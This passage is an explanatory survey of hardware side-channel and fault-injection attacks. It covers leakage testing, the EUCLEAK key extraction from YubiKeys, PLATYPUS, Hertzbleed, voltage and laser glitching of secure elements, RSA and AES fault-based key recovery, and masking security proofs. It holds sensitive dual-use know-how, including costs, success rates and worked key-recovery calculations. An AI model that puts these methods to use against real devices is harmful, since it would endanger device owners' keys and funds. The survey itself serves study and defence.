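For weak signals, the trace formula simplifies to about 2z²/ρ², and ρ² is close to the signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise therefore quadruples the number of traces needed. A designer who reduces the correlation from 0.1 to 0.01 forces the attacker to collect 100 times as many traces, which may be enough to protect a bank card that makes a few payments a day.

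The need for 277,000 encryptions gives much less protection to a chip that encrypts bulk data. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so that many encryptions cover only 4.4 megabytes. When Kocher and colleagues attacked the programmable chip, they had it encrypt one megabyte, which took about 80 milliseconds, and cut the recording into 65,536 traces. At that rate, 277,000 encryptions would take about a third of a second.

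An attacker can also remove some of the noise. Messerges and colleagues designed a filter matched to the shape of the expected spike, which raised their signal-to-noise ratio, measured in volts, from 17.3 to 23.2. Since that ratio grows with the square root of the number of traces, an attacker using the filter needs about 44 percent fewer traces to reach the same ratio. Random delays blur the spike by putting the same operation at a different point in each trace, but software can often realign the traces.

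Limiting how often a device uses a key can stop the attack altogether. An attacker who needs 277,000 traces can't collect enough if the device replaces the key after 1,000 uses. Kocher and colleagues proposed counting the uses and replacing the key by putting it through a hash function, which scrambles it irreversibly. Partial knowledge of the old key then reveals practically nothing about the new one. Both parties to an encrypted conversation have to change the key together. The limit also has to cover any master key from which the device derives the others, or the attacker will target that one instead.

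The right limit on how many times a key is used depends on how much each use reveals. A limit of 1,000 uses is useless for an RSA device that exposes its whole key in one trace, or for a smart card that a profiled attack can break in 15 traces. Kocher and colleagues recommended that designers decide how much leakage per use their cryptography can tolerate, and that reviewers check that the finished device stays within that amount. Masking, which splits secrets into random shares, can reduce what each trace reveals, but reviewers still have to find out how much leakage remains.

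### What a leakage test can show

Trying every known attack on a device takes a long time, so laboratories often start with a simpler test. They record one set of traces in which the device encrypts the same fixed message over and over, and another in which the messages are random. If the power consumption doesn't depend on the data, the two sets should look alike. Welch's t compares their averages at each instant:

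t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average of a set of traces, s² is its variance and n is the number of traces in it. Testers usually report a leak when t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. Without a leak, t would cross that threshold by chance at a given instant about once in 150,000 tries, so a trace with 300,000 samples would cross it about twice. Testers therefore commonly repeat the measurement and look for crossings at the same instants.

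*Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA* (Waszkiewicz, 2026) applied the test to AES running on a programmable chip. With 20,000 traces per configuration, the power measurements crossed the threshold at 84 points and the electromagnetic measurements at 10, so the design failed the international standard for such tests. Failing the test shows that the signal depends on the data, but it doesn't reveal the key or how many traces an attack would need.

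A device can pass the test and still leak. For a given leak, t grows with the square root of the number of traces. A leak that gives a t of 2 with 20,000 traces would reach 4.5 with about 100,000, so a device may pass simply because the laboratory collected too few traces. The basic test also compares averages one instant at a time, so it can miss a leak that changes only the spread of the measurements, or one that appears only when an attacker combines two instants. Attacks on masked devices exploit such leaks. A test covers only the operations and probe positions that the laboratory tried.

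Poorly prepared data can also hide a leak. Kocher and colleagues knew of several vulnerable products that had passed reviews because the reviewers processed the traces naively. They advised manufacturers to let reviewers switch off random delays during testing, so that the delays don't hide a leak that a more skilled attacker could find.

### EUCLEAK

Even much more thorough evaluations can miss a serious flaw. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) revealed one in the cryptographic software that Infineon, a large German chipmaker, supplies with its security chips. These chips store keys in passports, computers and login devices. The flaw had been there for 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations of the chips and software at the highest levels.

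EUCLEAK uses differences in timing that are visible in the chip's electromagnetic emissions, so it is closer to simple than to differential power analysis. It attacks ECDSA, a method of signing messages with a private key d. For each signature, the chip picks a secret random number k and computes:

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

The message digest h, the signature values r and s, and the constant N are all known to the attacker. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can therefore solve for d:

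d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

Infineon's software computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a long series of divisions. The time each division takes depends on the numbers involved. As a precaution, the software first multiplied k by a random number m and inverted the product, so the timings revealed km instead of k. But m had only 32 bits, so after recovering km from the timings, Roche could find k in seconds with a search whose effort grows with the square root of the number of possibilities.

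Roche spent two years on the project, with long breaks. He worked out the software's behavior on a smart card that let him choose the keys, then attacked a YubiKey 5Ci, a popular login device. He recorded 200 signatures and selected six, five of which were each enough to reveal the private key. Once he had opened the plastic case, recording took a few minutes and the analysis took about a day. He estimates that the necessary equipment costs about €10,000, though he used a more expensive oscilloscope on the YubiKey. A thief could use the private key to impersonate the owner on one account, but might also need the account's password. Roche still considers it safer to log in with an affected device than without one.

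Limiting key use would have offered little protection, because the attack needs only one signature with a clear enough measurement. Infineon responded by making m as long as k. The timings may still reveal km, but m then has far too many possible values to search.

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own cryptographic software in May 2024, but owners cannot update older keys, which remain vulnerable. The vulnerability record reproduced in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) covers the YubiKey 5 series before version 5.7.0 and Yubico's YubiHSM 2, a device that protects keys for servers, before version 2.4.0. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, early reports indicated that Yubico was refusing to exchange individuals' keys on the grounds that the risk was low. The article also quoted an official assurance that German government documents did not use the vulnerable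 combination of chip and software.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, later issued new certificates for three sets of Infineon's security chips for computers, now with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. By March 2025, Roche's talk *EUCLEAK* (2025) listed new software versions for three of the four affected chip families and none for the oldest, which includes the YubiKey's chip. Infineon had made no public statement.

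Repeating the measurement was easier than discovering the flaw. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group captured the relevant signal in two weeks with a homemade probe. The team didn't recover a key because the signal needed to be a little clearer and they ran out of time.

### Power analysis without physical access

Modern processors measure their own power consumption, so an attacker may not need an oscilloscope. In 2020 Lipp, Kogler and colleagues published PLATYPUS, an attack that used the energy counter built into Intel processors. On Linux, any program could read the counter without special permission. The counter updates only about once a millisecond, which is too slow to show a single encryption. But by making the processor repeat the same work and averaging many readings, the researchers could distinguish instructions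 and even the Hamming weights of the data. They recovered AES keys from the Linux kernel and from SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, which is an isolated area of the processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. Recovery took between 26 and 277 hours, depending on how much other activity there was.

Linux developers responded by letting only administrators read the counter. That protects against ordinary programs but not against a malicious administrator, whom SGX is supposed to keep out. Intel therefore also changed the processor's internal software, its microcode, so that with SGX enabled, the readings no longer differ clearly when the same instruction processes different data.

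Hertzbleed, published by Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues in 2022, exploits differences in power consumption by measuring only how long a server takes to answer. A processor that reaches its power or heat limit lowers its clock frequency, so data that takes more power to process can make a program run more slowly, even if it executes the same instructions in the same number of cycles. The attack was tested on SIKE, a method of agreeing on encryption keys, using inputs that made the computation keep operating on zeros if a key bit had a certain value. Processing zeros uses less power, so the answers came back slightly sooner. Recovering a full key took 36 hours on one implementation and 89 on another.

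Mathematicians broke SIKE itself a few weeks later, but the underlying effect still matters because it undermines the usual defense against timing attacks, which is to write code that always takes the same number of cycles. In 2023, members of the same group extended the method to other cryptographic software and to information shown in a web browser.

As of 2026, updated systems restrict or blur the counter readings that PLATYPUS used. Intel and AMD did not issue a microcode patch for Hertzbleed, because processors are meant to slow down under heavy load. Turning off the fastest clock speeds can prevent the frequency from changing in many cases, but it greatly reduces performance. The companies instead advised programmers to protect vulnerable cryptographic code with existing countermeasures against power analysis, including masking and regular key changes, so protection against Hertzbleed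 depends on the cryptographic software that each server runs.

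## Fault injection with voltage, clocks, electromagnetic pulses and lasers

Fault injection deliberately causes the kinds of errors that also happen, rarely, by accident. According to Liu and colleagues, the first report of cosmic rays upsetting satellite electronics, in 1975, described four errors in 17 years of operation. At that rate, an error has a negligible chance of hitting the one instruction guarding a password. But an attacker can choose when to cause an error, often choose where, and keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and takes a second, the average wait is less than three hours.

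### Fault models

A fault model states which errors an attacker can cause, where and how often. Any claim that a device resists faults depends on one. Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, list the models that researchers commonly use:

- **Bit flip:** the attacker inverts a bit of their choice, for example in the stored weights of a neural network.
- **Bit set or reset:** the attacker forces a chosen bit to 1 or to 0.
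- **Random byte:** a particular byte changes to an unpredictable value.
- **Instruction skip:** the processor passes over one instruction.
- **Execution fault:** a programmable chip processes a wrong value because a signal arrived late.
- **Stuck-at fault:** a stored value changes permanently.

A defense against one kind of error may do nothing against another. Memory with error-correcting codes can repair a flipped bit in stored data, but it doesn't detect when the processor skips an instruction.

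Baksi, Bhasin and colleagues observe in *Fault Attacks In Symmetric Key Cryptosystems* that most published attacks on ciphers assume only one injection per run. This is a modest requirement for an attack, but it is risky to design a defense around it, because several recent attacks on hardened chips needed two well-timed faults and the attackers succeeded in injecting both.

### Disturbing the clock or the supply voltage

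An early clock edge and a dip in the supply voltage both make a signal arrive too late for the clock edge that should capture it. Clock glitches can be timed more precisely because the attacker supplies the clock and can shorten a single chosen cycle. Liu and colleagues review some experiments in which precisely timed clock glitches worked every time. Clock glitching only works on chips that use an external clock, as many smart cards do.

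Voltage glitches also work on chips with an internal clock, but the attacker has to reach the supply line. Even an upward spike can cause the same error as a voltage drop, because the voltage oscillates afterward and briefly falls below normal. Breier and Hou cite attacks on the protected enclaves of Intel and AMD processors that used a $30 controller board, though the attackers needed deep knowledge of the processors.

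A voltage glitch usually reaches the whole chip, so it may crash the device before it causes a useful error. In *GlitchSnipe*, Khojasteh Dana, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues (2026) disturbed transistors in a particular region by adding a steady wave of a single frequency to the supply voltage. A sudden pulse contains many frequencies, and the wiring that distributes power inside a chip carries each one differently. They mapped several programmable chips this way and caused localized faults in simple control circuits and in AES. Moving a circuit slightly on the chip made it noticeably easier or harder to disturb.

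That result makes voltage attacks more like electromagnetic ones, without requiring a coil. However, the researchers made their maps using sensors spread across the chip. Users can build such sensors into a programmable chip but not into an ordinary processor, so mapping a processor would require another method.

### Electromagnetic pulses and light

For an electromagnetic pulse, the attacker holds a small coil just above the chip and sends a sudden current through it. The changing magnetic field induces a voltage in any loop of wiring below. For a loop of area A in a uniform field B that passes straight through it, the size of that voltage is:

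V = A × (change in B) / (time taken)

A magnetic field that changes by 0.1 tesla in 10 nanoseconds induces 1 volt, about the supply voltage of many chips, in a loop of 0.1 square millimeters. The disturbance can delay signals or directly upset the flip-flops that capture them, and Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which both seemed to happen. The pulse passes through an ordinary plastic package and affects mainly the area under the coil. Attackers can also use a continuous wave to disturb analog circuits, such as an internal clock or a random number generator.

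A laser is even more precise, but the attacker has to open the package. The beam usually enters through the back of the chip, because metal wiring covers the front. Infrared light penetrates silicon, though the attacker may need to grind the chip thinner first. Smaller transistors are harder to hit individually, but Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment that changed individual bits on a chip with 45-nanometer features.

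Some optical attacks don't need a laboratory. The first published one, in 2002, used a second-hand camera flash that cost $30. An X-ray beam can hit a single transistor through an unopened package, but Breier and Hou put the cost of such techniques in the millions of dollars and consider them relevant mainly to very critical systems, such as military communications.

The table combines cost estimates from Breier and Hou with Baksi and colleagues' ratings of precision.

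| Method | Where it acts | Precision in time | Preparation | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | Whole chip | High | Control of an external clock | Under $130 |
| Voltage glitch | Usually the whole chip | Moderate | Connection to the supply line | From about $30 |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Area under the coil | Moderate | Coil close to the chip | About $3,300 to $30,000 |
| Laser | Small spot | High | Open package, sometimes thinner silicon | $500 to about $100,000 |

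Liu and colleagues give typical success rates of 1.4 percent for clock and voltage glitches, about 2 percent for electromagnetic pulses and almost 100 percent for lasers. These figures come from individual experiments and are a poor guide to other chips. The success rate can depend more on the target and the error the attacker needs than on the method.

### Skipping a check

Many attackers use a fault to bypass a security check. In secure boot, for example, permanent code in the chip (the boot ROM) checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program before running it. That program then checks the one after it, and so on. Forging a signature is infeasible, but each check ends in a yes-or-no decision that may depend on a handful of instructions. If a fault makes the processor skip the right instruction, it runs the next program even if the signature is invalid.

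Raspberry Pi tested its defenses against fault injection in public. Its RP2350 microcontroller, which costs about a dollar, has detectors that halt it when they sense a voltage glitch, and its startup code uses random delays and repeated checks. In 2024 the company offered $10,000 to anyone who could read a secret from a locked chip. When nobody had succeeded after a month, it extended the deadline and doubled the prize. It eventually paid four winners in full.

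Muench and colleagues explain how two of the attacks avoided the glitch detectors. Muench used voltage glitches while the chip ran its USB startup code, which uses a slower clock than the detectors were calibrated for. The routine that accepts a reboot command was protected against faults, but it passed the command to another routine that assumed its inputs were safe. Skipping one instruction there made the chip run unsigned code.

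Another team, from the security company Hextree, used electromagnetic pulses, which can miss the detectors. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* points out that the chip has only four detectors. Hextree's attack needed two faults, which together stopped the chip from locking the part of memory that held the secret.

Aedan Cullen exploited one of the chip's safeguards. When the chip reads its security settings at startup, it also reads a known test value to check that the power hasn't failed. Cullen found that if the memory lost power right after that reading, it kept returning the test value. The chip then used the test value as its security settings, and that pattern of bits switched on debugging access.

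Raspberry Pi acknowledged in *Security through Transparency* that it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults and the cost of laser attacks. Its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced a revised chip that fixed four of the five published vulnerabilities. The fifth, which the revision did not fix, is that an attacker can read the memory with an ion beam, though users can make this harder by storing their secrets differently. Plin's laser attack, described earlier, came after this revision.

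Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, held out much longer. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes random delays and layers of redundancy in a boot ROM meant to withstand several targeted glitches. The speaker, Markus Gaasedelen, defeated it with two dips in the supply voltage. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) explains that the first made the processor skip the loop that sets up memory protection. The second disrupted a copying operation, so the processor jumped to data Gaasedelen controlled.

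Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* puts the chance of success at about 1 percent for each glitch and about 1 in 10,000 for the pair. Finding settings that worked even that often took millions of trial runs. The console requires two valid signatures on its firmware, but the attack took control before the console checked either one. Microsoft can't patch the flaw because the code is part of the silicon. The attack only works on the original model, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*.

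### Two attacks on secure elements

Secure elements are chips designed to resist physical attack. In 2026, Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, broke two used in other companies' wallets.

Tangem's wallet is a card with a Samsung chip that holds the key to its owner's cryptocurrency. The chip has an EAL6+ certificate, one of the highest levels in the international evaluation scheme. An owner who forgets the password can reset it with a second card. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* targeted the check that such a recovery was in progress. The researchers recorded traces of the card's electromagnetic emissions during a permitted reset and a refused one, and used the point where the traces diverged to estimate when the check took place.

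The team had almost no information about the chip's layout, and the chip seemed to count attacks. It apparently made an unexpected write to memory when it detected a fault, and cards stopped working after about 256 of these writes. The team learned to recognize the start of such a write on the power trace and cut the power before it finished, which extended a card's life from minutes to more than a day.

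Faults in the memory areas gave them nothing useful, probably because of error-correcting codes, but faults in the general logic did. Once they had narrowed the search, resetting a password took about an hour. They then repeated the attack on two more cards and estimate that each new card takes about two hours. The laboratory equipment cost about $250,000.

With a new password, the thief can use the card to sign transactions and take the money, even though the attack doesn't extract the key. Turning off password recovery doesn't help, because the vulnerable check is still there. Tangem can't update cards already in use, but the damage to a stolen card would be obvious if the thief returned it. Ledger Donjon blames Tangem's software for relying on a single check, and says the Samsung chip's own defenses were formidable.

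The other chip, Tropic Square's TROPIC01, has a largely public design, which helped the attackers find its weak point, a comparison at the end of signature verification. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* notes that the chip's signing software makes a similar comparison twice as a precaution, but the boot ROM checks only once. A laser pulse during the last 10 microseconds of verification made the chip accept an invalid signature. The researchers needed one fault to install their own firmware and another to start it, which took about an hour in total. The chip's laser detectors were on, but the attack didn't set them off at some positions.

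Ledger Donjon could run its own code, but this did not immediately give it the stored secrets. They are held in a separate circuit that the main processor can't read. The circuit releases a secret only for the right input and limits the number of attempts. Ledger Donjon tried for a month to bypass this circuit with more laser faults and failed.

Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) reports that the company's own engineers later found a way for an attacker who can already run code on the chip to get around this barrier. Ledger Donjon looked again and also found one. Both have withheld the details, and Tropic Square plans to publish a full report in spring 2027. Trezor (2026), which uses the chip in one of its wallets but doesn't rely on it alone, maintains that the attack can't expose a user's PIN, funds or backup.

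Tropic Square first responded by disabling the maintenance mode in which the chip accepts new firmware. Ledger Donjon got around this by injecting a fault that made the chip reject its genuine firmware, after which it entered maintenance mode anyway. That extra fault worked almost 90 percent of the time, and the whole attack still took less than an hour. Requiring an extra fault helps much less if the attacker can retry it many times a second. Tropic Square planned to deliver chips with stronger hardware in late 2026.

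### Finding an RSA key from a wrong signature

A fault can also reveal a key if the device outputs the wrong result. The classic example is RSA. The public key consists of a number N, which is the product of two secret primes p and q, and an exponent e. The device signs a message m by raising it to a secret exponent d, and anyone can check the signature s:

s = m^d mod N

s^e mod N = m

Anyone who can factor N can calculate d, but no publicly known method can factor the N of a full-size key in a reasonable time.

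To save time, devices often calculate the signature separately modulo p and modulo q. The Chinese remainder theorem then gives the only number below N that has both remainders. This is about four times as fast as working modulo N. Suppose that p = 11, q = 13, N = 143, e = 7 and the message is 9. The secret exponent is 103, because 7 × 103 = 721, which is one more than a multiple of (11 − 1)(13 − 1) = 120. The two halves are:

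9^103 mod 11 = 3

9^103 mod 13 = 9

The only number below 143 with these remainders is 113, which is the correct signature. If a fault changes the second remainder from 9 to 10, the device combines 3 and 10 and outputs 36.

Both signatures have a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, so their difference must be a multiple of 11. It isn't a multiple of 13, because the remainders modulo 13 differ. The greatest common divisor of the difference and N is therefore one of the secret primes:

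gcd(113 − 36, 143) = gcd(77, 143) = 11

Dividing 143 by 11 gives 13, and the attacker can then calculate d. A computer can find the greatest common divisor almost instantly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton published this attack in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (1997). Any wrong remainder modulo 13 would have worked as well as 10, so the attacker only has to disturb one half of the calculation and leave the other alone.

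Arjen Lenstra showed in a memo of September 1996 that the attacker doesn't need the correct signature. It is enough to raise the faulty one to the public exponent and compare the result with the message:

36^7 mod 143 = 75

gcd(75 − 9, 143) = gcd(66, 143) = 11

This makes the attack more practical because some devices never sign the same message twice. For example, a server may sign a fresh value for each connection, but whoever connects knows that value.

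Joye, Lenstra and Quisquater identify three conditions for such attacks: the attacker knows the message as signed, the right sort of fault occurs, and the device outputs the faulty signature. Preventing any one of them stops the attack. For example, a device can add random data to the message or check each signature before releasing it. Checking usually takes little computation because the public exponent e is small, but it adds a yes-or-no decision that a second fault might skip.

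Daněk and Novotný, in *How Primitive but How Effective*, tried Lenstra's attack, which needs only one usable faulty signature, on a commercial microcontroller with a dedicated RSA circuit. They used voltage glitches, three chips and three different 1,024-bit keys. Between 40 and 50 percent of the glitches produced a usable faulty signature, and fewer than 8 percent made the chip reset. When the same chip ran RSA in software, only 0.5 percent of the glitches produced a usable signature. Those attempts took almost 19 hours and succeeded about once every 20 minutes.

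The success rate on the dedicated circuit was probably high because the attack requires little precision. Daněk and Novotný spread their glitches over about half the calculation, and an error at any of many points in it was enough. They also made the attack easier by having the chip signal when the calculation was about to start, which a product wouldn't do.

Attacks on other algorithms need more faults. Boneh and colleagues estimated that breaking the Fiat–Shamir identification protocol would take about 10 faulty runs and breaking Schnorr's would take about 10,000.

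### Differential fault analysis of block ciphers

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir extended the idea to ciphers such as DES in 1997. In differential fault analysis, the attacker encrypts the same message twice, once normally and once with a fault near the end, and compares the outputs. AES is again a convenient example. In its last round, each byte x goes through the public table S and the cipher combines the result with a key byte K. If a fault changes x by a difference δ, the two output bytes are:

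C = S[x] ⊕ K

C′ = S[x ⊕ δ] ⊕ K

Combining the two outputs by exclusive-or cancels the key byte:

C ⊕ C′ = S[x] ⊕ S[x ⊕ δ]

The attacker can now test all 256 values of x. Suppose x is 15 and the fault flips its last bit, making it 14. The table's output changes from 118 to 171, and the exclusive-or of those two numbers is 221. Only two values of x, 14 and 15, give 221 when their last bit flips. If another fault flips the second-to-last bit, x becomes 13 and the difference is 161, which leaves only 13 and 15 as candidates. Only 15 fits both faults, so K is C ⊕ 118.

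The attacker needs two faults for each of the 16 bytes, or about 32 in total, to find the whole last-round key, and can then calculate the original 128-bit key from it. This assumes that the attacker knows which bit each fault flipped. With random faults, each comparison rules out fewer possibilities.

An earlier fault reveals more, because each round of AES mixes the bytes together. Changing one byte before the mixing step affects four bytes in the next round and all 16 in the round after that. One fault can then replace 16, but the attack needs more computation. Baksi and colleagues report that attackers commonly aim to use at most a few tens of faults, and that a single fault is sometimes enough to recover the entire key. Other variants need hundreds or thousands.

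Differential fault analysis fails if the attacker can't make the device repeat the same calculation. Some forms of encryption prevent this repetition by including a number that is never reused. A device can also withhold its output when it detects an error, but even that may leak information. Suppose a circuit calculates *a* AND *b*, and an attacker flips *a*. The output changes only if *b* is 1, so the attacker can work out *b* from whether the device reports an error, without seeing the wrong output. However, flipping a specific bit is much harder than causing a random error.

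### Faults caused by software alone

Software can cause faults by misusing a processor's power management. Breier and Hou describe one such attack, CLKSCREW, in which software on a Nexus 6 phone pushed the clock speed and voltage beyond their safe limits. At 1.2 gigahertz, the circuit in the earlier timing example would have only 0.83 nanoseconds for a step that takes 0.9.

CLKSCREW could cause random one-byte errors, which are enough for differential fault analysis. Other researchers used similar methods against Intel's SGX. Changing the voltage normally requires administrator rights, but SGX is supposed to keep its secrets even from administrators.

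Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading a neighboring row, and the attacker needs no special rights over the hardware. Memory cells constantly leak charge and have to be refreshed, and the repeated reading can drain a weak cell before its next refresh. The attacker can't choose which cells are weak, but can look for them and then arrange for the system to store something valuable there, such as the table that determines which parts of memory a program may access.

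Researchers have carried out Rowhammer attacks from web pages, on phones and between customers of cloud services. In one case they attacked a computer without running a program on it, by sending network packets through a system that lets computers access each other's memory directly.

An attacker who shares a chip with the victim can also inject faults by running a circuit that suddenly draws a lot of current, which can lower the supply voltage for the circuits around it. *PWNN* (Xu, Meschkov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this remotely, using a neural network designed to waste power, on the type of programmable chip that cloud providers use to run AI models.

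A locked server room therefore protects against only some fault attacks. Software attacks are limited to what the hardware lets a program do. A manufacturer can stop software from undervolting the processor by locking the voltage settings, but this doesn't stop an attacker who can attach a wire to the supply line. Rowhammer is harder to eliminate because the weakness is in the memory cells. Liu and colleagues note that it has grown worse as manufacturers have packed the cells closer together.

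## Masking and what can be proved about a chip that leaks

The secrecy proof for the PIN device did not cover the chip's power consumption. Masking does not stop this leak, but it changes the data that leaks. A masked device splits each secret value into random shares and computes on them without ever combining them. An incomplete set of shares reveals nothing about the secret. Engineers can then try to prove that a chip keeps its key secret as long as its leakage stays within stated limits. Belaïd notes in *Masking Security Proofs* that tests on a real device capture its actual leakage but may miss attacks, and that their results don't carry over to other devices. A proof covers every attack within its model, so its value depends on how well the model fits the chip.

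### One bit in two shares

To mask a secret bit b, the device picks a random bit r and stores two shares, r and b ⊕ r. If b is 0, the shares are 0 and 0 or 1 and 1. If b is 1, they are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. Each share is 1 half the time whatever b is, so an observer who sees only one share learns nothing about b. Ordinary differential power analysis fails for the same reason. Even with the correct key guess, each share is 1 equally often in both groups of traces, so the averages match.

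The two shares together still reveal the secret bit b. The number of ones is 0 or 2 when b is 0, and 1 when b is 1. The average is 1 in both cases but the variance differs, so an attacker who measures the total current of both shares can compare variances instead of averages. Noise hinders this attack more than it hinders a comparison of averages on an unmasked chip. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the random error in an average over N traces is about σ/√N, while the error in a variance is about σ²√(2/N). The attacker therefore needs a number of traces proportional to σ² without masking and to σ⁴ with two shares.

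### Why multiplication is expensive

In *DES and Differential Power Analysis*, Goubin and Patarin (1999) proposed masking for the DES cipher and pointed out that most of its steps need little change. To rearrange the bits of a masked value, the device rearranges the bits of each share separately. To combine two masked values by exclusive-or, it combines their first shares and then their second shares. The computation needed for these linear steps grows only in proportion to the number of shares.

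An AND gate, which multiplies two bits, is harder to mask because it mixes the shares of both inputs. If a = a₁ ⊕ a₂ and b = b₁ ⊕ b₂, then:

ab = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

The circuit has to turn these four products into two new shares without exposing anything on the way. Combining a₁b₁ with a₁b₂ gives a₁b, which is always 0 when b is 0 but is 1 half the time when b is 1, so that one wire would leak b. The solution is to add a fresh random bit z:

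z′ = (z ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ z

c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ z′

The two outputs c₁ and c₂ are shares of ab, because combining them cancels z. The brackets matter because if the circuit combined a₁b₂ with a₂b₁ before adding z, the result would always be 0 when a and b are both 0, but otherwise would be 0 or 1 with equal probability.

With n shares, each AND gate needs n² products and n(n − 1)/2 random bits. Three shares need 9 products and 3 random bits, and ten shares need 100 and 45. Designers therefore try to rewrite a cipher's S-boxes with as few multiplications as possible.

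### A theorem about needles

Ishai, Sahai and Wagner proved in *Private Circuits* (2003) that this construction can protect any circuit from an attacker who uses t needles to read t wires in each clock cycle. The attacker can move the needles between cycles but not during a cycle. Limiting the number of needles is reasonable because probing stations that can handle more of them cost considerably more. Any circuit with g gates has a masked version, with a size on the order of g × t², that computes the same function and reveals nothing extra to this attacker, even one with unlimited computing power.

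The proof uses an emulator, like the proof for the PIN device. The basic construction splits each secret into 2t + 1 numbered shares. Each wire in a masked AND gate involves at most two of those numbers, so t needles involve at most 2t of them. At least one share of every secret is missing, and without it the others are random bits. The emulator can therefore pick random bits and produce readings with exactly the same distribution as the real ones. Since it does this without using the secret, the real readings can't reveal it. A small change to the construction reduces the number of shares to t + 1.

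A designer who relies on the theorem has to predict how much the chip will leak, but not through which physical effect. The limit on how many wires an attacker can read is essential because, as Ishai and colleagues note, secrecy is generally impossible against an attacker who can read them all.

They also proposed hiding the useful wires among many useless ones, which is more efficient when t is very large. In *Secure Wire Shuffling in the Probing Model*, Coron and Spignoli reduced this method's overhead so that it grows only in proportion to t. For AES, the method outperforms ordinary masking only from about 6,000 probes.

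### From needles to noisy traces

A needle gives an exact reading of one wire, while a power trace contains a little information about all of them. Prouff and Rivain, in *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks* (2013), therefore assumed that every step of a computation reveals a noisy function of the data it handles. For n shares, they proved that the leakage from one encryption contains at most this many bits of information about the message and key:

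T/ωⁿ

T is roughly the number of operations in the cipher, with multiplications counted twice, and ω is a noise level that the designer chooses. If T is 1,000 and ω is 10, three shares limit the leak to 1 bit and six limit it to a thousandth of a bit. The proof has two demanding conditions. The device needs a component that replaces old shares with new ones without leaking anything, and the noise in each operation has to increase with the number of shares.

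Duc, Dziembowski and Faust, in *Unifying Leakage Models* (2014), removed the need for a leak-free component by linking noisy traces to probing needles. They first compared a noisy reading with a lottery in which the attacker gets the exact value with a small probability ε and otherwise gets nothing. An attacker with only the lottery results can generate readings with the same distribution as the real ones, so the real readings can't be more useful than the lottery results. If a value has F possibilities, ε is at most δ × F, where δ measures how far a reading shifts the odds between them and is 0 for pure noise.

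The noise on different wires is independent, so the attacker rarely wins more than twice the expected number of exact values. If the masked circuit can withstand that many needles, the 2003 theorem applies. For a circuit that has g gates before masking, Duc and colleagues proved that the leakage improves an attacker's chance of success by at most:

g × e^(−n/12), provided that δ ≤ 1/((28n + 16) × F)

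These bounds are too loose to certify a practical chip. For a 10,000-gate circuit that works on bytes, reducing the attacker's advantage to one in a million would take 277 shares and a δ below about 1 in 2 million. Duc and colleagues acknowledge that their result gives no meaningful bound for two, three or four shares. Later work, including Masure and Standaert's *Tight Bounds in the Noisy Leakage Model* and *Unifying Leakage Models on a Rényi Day*, has tightened such bounds.

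### What each extra share buys

Duc, Faust and Standaert, in *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete* (2015), compared the theory with simulated attacks on a cipher's S-box at hundreds of noise levels. They concluded that some of the large factors in the bounds came from the method of proof. If the noise is high enough and each share leaks independently, they conjectured, the number of traces needed is about:

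N ≈ c/Iⁿ

I is the information that one trace gives about one share, and c is a small constant that depends on the success rate the attacker wants. When the signal-to-noise ratio is low, I is roughly proportional to it, so the number of traces grows roughly as (1/signal-to-noise ratio)ⁿ. This agrees with the calculation for variances, where the number of traces needed for two shares was proportional to σ⁴. The table omits c and gives only orders of magnitude.

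| Shares | Products per AND gate | Traces at a ratio of 0.01 | Traces at a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10² | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 10⁴ | 10² |
| 3 | 9 | 10⁶ | 10³ |
| 4 | 16 | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |

At a ratio of 0.01, going from two shares to four means that multiplication takes four times the resources and the attack takes 10,000 times the effort. In the simulations, masking worked this well only at ratios below about 0.1. At a ratio near 1, extra shares add almost no protection, because the attacker can read each share from a few measurements and combine the shares.

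At the speed of the programmable chip that Kocher and colleagues attacked, an attacker could record 10⁶ traces in just over a second and 10⁸ in about two minutes. Six shares at a ratio of 0.01 would require 10¹² traces, or about two weeks of recording.

A masked multiplication with n shares also lets the attacker measure each share several times in one trace, because every share goes into n products. Averaging n independent readings raises the signal-to-noise ratio by up to a factor of n. With ten shares, a ratio of 0.01 could become 0.1, where masking starts to lose its effect. The proofs therefore require more noise as the number of shares increases.

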